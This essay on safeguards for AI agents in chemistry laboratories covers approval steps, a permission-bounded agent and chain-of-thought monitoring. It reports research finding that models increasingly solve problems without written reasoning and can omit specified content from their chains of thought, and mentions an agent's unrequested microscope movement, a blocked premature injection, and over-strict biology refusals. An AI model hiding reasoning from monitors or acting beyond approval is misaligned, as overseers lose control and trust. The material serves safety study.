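Unlike an agent deciding whether to refuse a request, a cloud laboratory can check the actual reagents, amounts and operations, however the user described the goal. Boiko and colleagues consider a fully monitored cloud laboratory safer than equipment simply connected to the internet, and describe the companies' screening and monitoring as an extra layer of protection. They don't report how often the screening catches harmful requests, and none of their own 11 requests reached it.

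A second safeguard adds little if it fails in the same cases as the first, for example because both consult the same list of substances. A reviewer who understands chemistry helps because their judgement doesn't depend on the list, as long as they aren't approving so many routine actions that they stop reading them.

The Chan–Lam project used several of these layers. OpenAI lists the following safeguards:

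- It chose a legitimate problem in medicinal chemistry, with no toxins, chemical weapons or requests for harmful compounds.
- GPT-5.4 had already been through relevant evaluations with the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models.
- The system was designed to refuse requests aimed at harmful uses.
- Chemists chose which proposals to test, reviewed the experimental plans and kept control of the equipment.

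The first safeguard probably did the most to make this project safe, but it also meant that the others were barely tested. Because the reaction was harmless, the lack of incidents isn't evidence that the refusals or the human review would stop a harmful one. OpenAI says that the project neither tested nor demonstrated whether the system could help with harmful applications.

### What withholding Coscientist's code cost

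Boiko and colleagues held back Coscientist's data, code and prompts for safety reasons, and at first said they would release them with later versions of the paper. In the journal version, published eight months later, they postponed full release until the United States regulates AI and its scientific uses. They let the journal's reviewers use a working version through a website and published a simpler implementation, which they warned might not produce the same results.

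This makes their findings hard to check. Another group can't run the original prompts to see whether Coscientist, which outperformed Bayesian optimisation, would also outperform a better baseline. Nor can it repeat the 11 requests to see whether the refusals came from GPT-4 or from the way the agent was set up. The source of the refusals matters for safety because other developers could copy a prompt that worked.

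Withholding the code probably gave only modest protection. It may have delayed someone with little programming skill, but it wouldn't have stopped a capable group. The team says that people can reproduce the outcomes with publicly available software for building agents, and ChemCrow's developers have since published code for a similar system. GPT-4, which did most of the reasoning, was available to paying customers. The case for withholding the code was stronger in April 2023, when few such agents existed and nobody knew how much the extra software added to GPT-4's abilities.

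### How Anthropic classifies chemical risk

Developers now test a model for dangerous chemical and biological abilities before releasing it, and use the results to decide which safeguards it needs. Anthropic's documentation for Claude Mythos 5.1 defines two thresholds. A model reaches CB-1 if it could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known weapon, and CB-2 if it could do the job of the experts whose scarcity limits the development of new weapons.

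Anthropic treats Claude Opus 5.5 as having reached CB-1 but not CB-2. It performed much like Mythos 5.1 in the tests and shared several of the weaknesses that had kept that model below CB-2. Anthropic therefore released it with the same expanded biological safeguards as Claude Fable 5. Applying the thresholds still takes judgement, and Anthropic said it was somewhat uncertain about where Mythos 5.1 fell.

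The thresholds cover both chemistry and biology, but biology has received more attention. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) records that testing of Claude Sonnet 4.5 prioritised biological risks and included no tests for chemical risk. Sonnet 4.5 is an older model, so this doesn't show what Anthropic tests now. A chemistry laboratory should still ask which chemical tests support a "chemical and biological" rating. The rating describes a model, while the laboratory's agent may also include a route planner, a reaction database and a robot.

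### Open tools or restricted access

Bran and colleagues argue for open and transparent science because it lets more people examine an agent and report its faults. Sharing also helps small research groups that can't afford to build their own system, as Boiko and colleagues point out even though they withheld their code. Most of ChemCrow's tools do harmless things such as finding a molecular weight or a price. Restricting a whole agent because a few of its functions are risky would take the harmless ones away from everyone.

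Restrictions on models also hinder honest users. *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Anthropic cut Claude Fable 5's biology blocks by about 85% in August 2026 because they were stopping too many legitimate requests. The company still barred work, such as virology and toxicology, that people could also use to cause harm. To handle a substance safely, a chemist may need to know how it harms people, so a filter that blocks such questions reduces the risk of misuse but may make an accident more likely.

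The case for restricting these systems is that they now give real help to people without training. Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK’s AISI finds* describes studies by the UK AI Security Institute in which novices with access to a language model could succeed at hard laboratory tasks. For one virology task, non-experts were almost five times as likely to write a feasible protocol with AI as with the internet alone. The models were also more helpful than PhD-level experts at working out why an experiment had failed. The virology result doesn't carry over directly to chemistry, where the obstacles are different, and writing a protocol is easier than carrying it out. But troubleshooting help, which is difficult to get from a book, is useful in any laboratory.

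A developer can loosen a restriction that proves too strict, but it can't take back code or model weights once it has published them. That is a good reason to be cautious with the few functions that could contribute to serious harm, but not to close everything else. SecureBio sorts its biology prompts in roughly this way. It would restrict the most dangerous topics, give verified researchers access to potentially risky ones and leave the rest open to everyone. A similar compromise for Coscientist would have been to give independent chemists the monitored access that the journal's reviewers had, so that they could repeat the experiments and the safety test without the team publishing the code.

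## Deciding which steps a person must approve

A laboratory that lets an agent use its equipment has to decide where to put approval steps, where the agent can't continue until a person or a fixed rule permits it. Requiring a person to approve every step would be slow, and someone who signs off hundreds of routine steps a day probably won't read them all carefully. It makes more sense to ask for a person's approval only where an error would be expensive or permanent and the person could spot it.

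### Six places to step in

| Point | What an error costs | Can people undo it? | Who can catch it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal | Every later step serves the wrong aim | Easily, before work starts | The person who will use the result |
| Shortlist of ideas | Wasted experiments, or a good idea that nobody tests | Yes, if someone notices | A specialist in that reaction or disease |
| Written plan | A wasted run or an accident | Only until the run starts | Someone who has done similar experiments |
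| Physical action | Lost samples, damage or injury | Often not | The equipment's operator, helped by fixed limits |
| Reading of the data | A wrong conclusion, which may steer the next experiments | Yes, if the raw files survive | A specialist in that measurement |
| Published claim | Other people's time, and sometimes patients' health | Only partly | Experts outside the team |

A recent experiment in Toronto went through all six. Liu, Isbrandt and colleagues (2026), in *Closing the Analyze-to-Design Gap*, used an agent to help find the best oxidant for joining two molecules of p-toluidine into an orange azo compound related to many dyes. The plate held four controls and 24 reactions, which tested six oxidants or oxidant mixtures at four doses each.

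The researchers asked the agent for the conditions that made the most product. If they had asked for the conditions that used up the most p-toluidine, the agent would have favoured the bleach mixtures, which consumed nearly all the p-toluidine but made very little product. Researchers can change the goal by rewriting one sentence before the experiment, but if they change it afterwards they may have to run a new experiment.

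The agent drew up the shortlist from the oxidants in the laboratory, and chemists reviewed it. Leaving out potassium permanganate would have been the worst mistake, because the best well with any other oxidant gave only about 8% as much product, and nothing in the data would have revealed the omission. A chemist might also have asked about manganese dioxide, which the team used to make a pure sample of the product for comparison. Manganese dioxide doesn't dissolve, so it would have been awkward to pipette.

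Experts are probably better at removing impossible or dangerous ideas from a shortlist than at picking the best one. Google DeepMind's *Conjecture Machines* (2026) describes a search for existing drugs that might treat liver scarring, in which the Stanford researcher Gary Peltz chose two candidates and Google's Co-Scientist chose three. In tests on human liver cells, neither of Peltz's drugs helped, but two of the agent's did. Five drugs are too few for a fair comparison, but a reviewer who removes every idea they doubt may remove good ones.

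The written plan gave the volume of each solution. The volume for Oxone, one of the oxidants, is easy to get wrong because each unit of the salt contains two units of active oxidant. A planner that overlooked this would add double the intended dose. Code can check the multiplication, but someone has to know the salt's composition. A reviewer could also have asked for repeats, since each condition had one well and a 96-well plate has room for three copies of all 28. Repeats would have meant more pipetting at this stage, but adding them later requires a new plate and another 16-hour reaction.

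People filled the plate by hand, so the agent's only physical action was to have an instrument inject samples. Each injection used 0.2 microlitres, and the laboratory could usually repeat a bad one. If an agent did the mixing, a person should approve at least the first run of each new combination, because nobody can take an oxidant back out of a well. Fixed limits are better than a person at stopping actions that nobody requested, such as the microscope agent's movement of the tip, because the person may learn of them only afterwards.

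Two wells showed no sign of a reference substance that people had added to every well. The agent flagged these as possible failed transfers, where a careless analysis might have recorded a yield of zero. In the weakest reactions, it detected an impurity that was adding to the product's signal, so it reported those amounts as upper limits. Three organic chemists agreed with its identification of the product, and the pure sample confirmed it.

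The claim that permanganate was the best of these oxidants is safe, since even its worst well gave over three times as much product as any other oxidant. The best dose is much less certain. As the dose doubled from well to well, the four permanganate wells gave 30%, 78%, 27% and 100% of the top result. These swings may be a real effect of dose or just variation between wells, and one well per dose isn't enough to tell which. An outside chemist would probably ask for repeats before publication. A correction made after publication may not reach everyone, as with A-Lab's 41 "new" compounds, which people continued to cite.

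For a screen like this, people should approve the goal, the plan and the claim, because each occurs only once and an error in it affects everything else. The agent can decide the order of the injections.

### An agent with bounded permissions

Liu and colleagues' agent may freely search the literature, read the laboratory's records and analyse data. Any action that changes the state of the equipment needs authorisation, must pass a series of checks and is logged.

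Before a campaign, the agent drafts its own limits: the objective, the measure of success, the instrument method, the injection volume, the maximum number of injections and the wells it may use. A researcher approves these once and separately switches on execution. The agent can then choose and submit measurements without further approval. An emergency stop overrides both permissions.

Each request goes through checks in ordinary code:

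1. The agent's program compares the request with the approved limits and confirms that execution is on and the emergency stop is off.
2. The laboratory's server confirms that the sample exists and belongs to the right project, and creates a record of the measurement.
3. Software on the instrument's computer checks that the method is on an approved list, that nobody else is using the instrument and that the queue has room.

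If a check fails, the agent receives an error message explaining why. When the agent tried to inject a sample before the researcher had enabled execution, the software blocked the injection, and the agent posted the request in a shared workspace for the researcher to review.

The team tested the system on an instrument that combines liquid chromatography with mass spectrometry. During the live campaign, the agent made 465 tool calls, and the checks rejected or deferred 12 of them. Only one of the 12, that early injection, concerned permission. Two others were attempts to start a campaign that already existed, and the remaining nine involved practical problems such as repeated calls, wells already in the queue and an instrument in use.

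No request in the live run used an unapproved method or exceeded the injection limit, so the run didn't test whether the software would block such a request. Nobody used the emergency stop either. Liu and colleagues say their checks cover what reaches the instrument and don't assess whether an experiment is hazardous. They suggest adding a chemical-safety agent before a person approves the limits.

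The campaign also exposed a way around the approval step. About 20 minutes after approving a limit of 20 injections, the researcher asked the agent to measure every well and raised the limit to 30. The interface had no way to amend an approved campaign, so the change went straight into the database. The change was harmless and the researcher wanted it, but a laboratory that changes limits this way loses the benefit of having someone approve them. The limit also didn't cover the 11 single injections the agent made before the researcher approved the campaign.

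### The seventh injection

The researcher had asked for every well in the live campaign, so that campaign couldn't show whether the agent made good selections. Liu and colleagues tested this by replaying the archived data in 23 campaigns, with limits of 1 to 28 injections. A simulated instrument returned the stored file for each well the agent selected. The agent used Claude Opus 5.

The agent typically found the best condition at about its seventh injection, compared with an average of 14.5 for a random order. It never found the best condition with one or two injections, found it in two of three campaigns with four, and found it every time with eight or more. At 15 minutes per injection, stopping at the seventh would save nearly two hours of instrument time.

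Random order is a weak comparison, as the team acknowledges. A simple rule would do about as well on this plate. The rule would measure one randomly chosen dose of each of the six oxidants, then the other three doses of whichever oxidant did best. Every dose of permanganate beat every dose of the other oxidants, so the rule would always pick permanganate. It would reach the best well after 6.9 injections on average and nine at most. The agent still had to interpret the measurements, which the rule doesn't do, but its choice of wells is no evidence that choosing them requires a language model.

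The injection limit also changed how the agent searched. In the one campaign with 28 injections, enough for the whole plate, it worked through the wells in order and didn't reach the best one until the 21st injection. This is only one run, but it suggests that the person approving the limits should specify whether the aim is to find the best condition quickly or to measure them all.

All replays with 12 or more injections recovered the archived ranking of the six oxidants. However, three of the oxidants gave results too close to rank reliably, and replays that read the same files can reproduce an order that a second plate might not.

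### Supervision overnight

In the live campaign, the agent submitted 13 wells and analysed 16 results during a stretch of 8 hours and 27 minutes without a message from the researcher. Other laboratories now run this way routinely. *Autonomous labs are running science experiments 24/7* (Sisson, 2026) describes a night at Berkeley's A-Lab, which has added an AI agent that interprets results and proposes the next experiments. If a rack jams, a sample spills or an ingredient runs out, the work stops and a sleeping graduate student gets an alert. The student logs in from bed, looks through the laboratory's cameras and tries to fix the problem.

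People at the laboratory also refine the machines, set the direction of the research and decide what to test next. The laboratory works roughly 100 times as fast as a human researcher, so nobody could examine each result as closely as they would examine results from their own experiments.

Alerts are a good way to supervise the physical work, because a jammed rack is easy to detect. They don't catch a wrong interpretation of the data, because the robots keep running normally. A-Lab's best-known problem was of this kind, and Sisson reports that *Nature* has since corrected the disputed 2023 paper on the lab's new materials. A laboratory with an overnight alarm for its robots should also have a check on its data, such as a rule that holds a result for a specialist whenever two structures fit it almost equally well. The student who can free a rack remotely may not be the right person to judge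 an X-ray pattern.

### Safeguards or autonomy first

In *Prioritizing Safeguarding Over Autonomy*, Tang and colleagues (2024) argue that developers should make scientific agents safe before making them more independent. They classify the risks by the user's intentions, the scientific field and the possible effects on the surroundings. To reduce these risks, they propose combining three measures: regulating the people involved, training agents to align with human intentions, and using feedback from an agent's environment to help control it.

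*Towards Scientific Intelligence* (2025), a survey of scientific agents, discusses their argument alongside a more radical one from Bengio and colleagues, who propose a "Scientist AI" that explains but doesn't act on its own. In the Toronto experiment, such a system could have interpreted the measurements while a person or a fixed script chose the wells. Judging by the simple rule above, the laboratory would have lost very little by this. The loss would be greater in experiments where each choice depends on a subtle reading of the last result.

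Builders of self-driving laboratories object that constant human involvement limits speed and scale. Liu and colleagues point out that many decisions between experiments need scientific judgement but are repetitive, and they want people to handle the exceptions. Approving every sample individually does limit throughput. An instrument that takes 15 minutes per sample can run 96 samples a day, but only 32 if a person working eight hours must approve each one, even if the approvals themselves take no time. Approving a batch in the evening would let the instrument run overnight, but a batch approval is much the same as a campaign limit.

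The builders see risks as well as benefits. King expects AI scientists to make research faster, cheaper and more reproducible, but he warns that they could automate error and connect scientific reasoning directly to dangerous physical actions. Smith reports that Coscientist's makers see the researcher becoming "a director of AI-driven discovery" but warn that an invented procedure could lead someone to mix incompatible chemicals.

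Tang and colleagues don't ask for a person to approve every step, and Liu and colleagues still want some approval. They disagree about what a laboratory should have in place before it lets an agent act alone. By Tang and colleagues' priorities, the Toronto team should have tested its emergency stop before leaving the agent to work unsupervised. Skipping that test was reasonable for tiny injections of finished samples, but it wouldn't be for an agent that heats reactions overnight, since the test takes only an afternoon. The case for putting safeguards first is therefore strongest where a mistake could hurt someone, while the builders have the better argument about repeated measurements.

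### Reading the agent's reasoning

A possible compromise is to let the agent act but have someone read its reasoning. Many models write out a chain of thought, a text in which they work through a problem before answering. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Mikulik and colleagues, 2025) recommends monitoring this text for signs that a model intends to misbehave, alongside other safety methods. It cautions that monitoring will miss some misbehaviour and that the opportunity to monitor models this way may be fragile.

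This could also help a laboratory catch honest mistakes. If the agent writes that it is treating a year-old bottle of bleach as full strength, a chemist can correct it before the plate is ruined. OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that's good*, from March 2026, gives some reassurance about trusting the text. It found that models had little ability to control what their reasoning showed, which made it harder for them to hide anything.

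By the end of the year the evidence was less encouraging. In May, the UK AI Security Institute's (AISI) *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?* had drawn on 25 expert interviews to examine how oversight might weaken. AISI then measured the properties relevant to oversight while testing new models before release. Its *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several of these properties are weakening. The technical report, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues' *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (2026), adds that some are weakening faster than AISI had expected.

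One of these properties is how much a model needs to write down. According to a Chinese news report by 张, GPT-6 Astra could, without any written working, solve mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. For earlier models, the limit was about 6 minutes. Recent models were also better at leaving specified content out of their reasoning when told to, although they struggled to keep this up over tens of thousands of words. The institute doesn't know how often models leave content out in ordinary use, without being told to.

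Pachocki and colleagues at OpenAI (2026) reached a similar conclusion in *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, which studies how training affects the same two abilities. Better basic training improves a model's reasoning without written steps, while reinforcement learning can increase its control over what it writes. The researchers call these abilities imperfect measures of how easily someone can monitor a model, but expect monitoring to become harder as models become more capable.

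This research is mostly concerned with deliberate misbehaviour, but a model's ability to solve problems without writing out its reasoning also matters for ordinary errors. Working out the volumes for a 28-well plate is far easier than a 40-minute competition problem, and a current model could do it without writing a line. If it forgot that Oxone contains a double dose of oxidant, a reader would find no trace of the mistake in its written reasoning, even if the model had no intention of hiding it.

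People may also be reading something other than the original chain of thought. OpenAI's published account of how GPT-5.4 arrived at the TEMPO idea, for example, was an edited summary. A chain of thought is still useful for finding out why an agent chose a strange experiment, and a worrying sentence in it is a good reason to stop, but finding nothing unusual is not a good reason to approve. The reviewer should see the exact volumes, commands and structures that will reach the equipment. In ChatInvent, one agent sometimes passed on a shortened molecule, and sound reasoning about the original molecule would not have helped a reviewer notice the change.

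### The backlog of untested ideas

Checking takes time, and agents are giving people more to check. Codreanu, Imas and colleagues (2026), in *AI in Science*, combined a survey of more than 600 scientists with data on how people use AI. The scientists said AI saved them nearly seven hours a week on average, most of which they put back into research. They also reported a growing backlog of untested hypotheses.

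According to Hall's *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments* (September 2026), about 41% of the scientists in the survey said their backlog had grown, and about 44% said their main bottleneck had moved to later stages such as experiments and data collection. Of those who saved time, 89% spent more than a tenth of it checking the AI's output, and 46% spent more than a quarter, which is over an hour and three quarters for someone who saves seven hours.

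These are the scientists' own estimates, and Hall notes that the researchers recruited them through online panels, which may have attracted frequent AI users. The survey also covered AI use in general, so it doesn't measure how much checking a laboratory agent creates. The direction of the result is still plausible, because a model can suggest a hundred more oxidants in a minute, while the Toronto reaction takes 16 hours.

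More robots would shorten the wait for experiments, but proposals would still have to wait for experts to review them. Google DeepMind quotes Vivek Natarajan, one of Co-Scientist's leaders, as saying that a single hallucinated claim on page 10 can invalidate an entire output, and adds that catching it can take a scientist with deep expertise. If an agent writes 20 ten-page proposals, someone has to read 200 pages to find one that relies on an invented fact.

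Code should therefore do all the checking it can before a person sees a proposal. It can confirm that a cited paper exists, that the atoms balance and that the reagents are in stock, leaving the specialist to judge whether the idea makes sense. A laboratory can also tell the agent to submit fewer proposals, because it is more useful for a chemist to read five properly than to skim 50.

### Approving by habit

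An approval step can fail even when the right person reviews the plans. If one plan in 100 has a serious fault and a chemist reviews 20 plans a day, the chemist will receive a faulty one about once a week. A chemist who approved every plan without reading it would be right 99% of the time, and could easily come to think of the agent as reliable and the review as a formality.

There is little direct evidence on how often this happens in laboratories that use agents. The closest is an analysis by Liao, Shan and Chatterji (2026), in *Science at the Frontier*, of over half a million messages that 1,819 academic scientists sent to ChatGPT. On average, the scientists followed up on its output after about a third of their requests, for example by asking it to clarify, check or revise something.

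About two-thirds of requests had no follow-up, but people didn't necessarily accept those answers blindly. They may have checked them at the bench or in a paper, or asked for something too trivial to need checking. Within the same kind of task, they followed up more often when the request needed greater expertise, which is the opposite of approving by habit. But the scientists in these chats had asked their own questions and presumably wanted the answers, whereas someone reviewing an approval queue at the end of a long day may mainly want to clear it.

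A laboratory can measure the problem by slipping faulty plans into the queue, blocking them from reaching the equipment, and counting how many the reviewer catches. The faults should resemble real ones, such as a double dose of Oxone or a missing control. The test needs a fair number of them, because a reviewer who catches ten out of ten could still be missing about a quarter of all faults, at the usual 95% confidence level.

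If reviewers miss many of the planted faults, requiring a second signature may not help, since each reviewer can assume that the other has read the plan. It would be better to cut the number of approvals, as Liu and colleagues did by having the researcher approve a whole campaign at once, and to have the software enforce a rule against any fault that reviewers keep missing.
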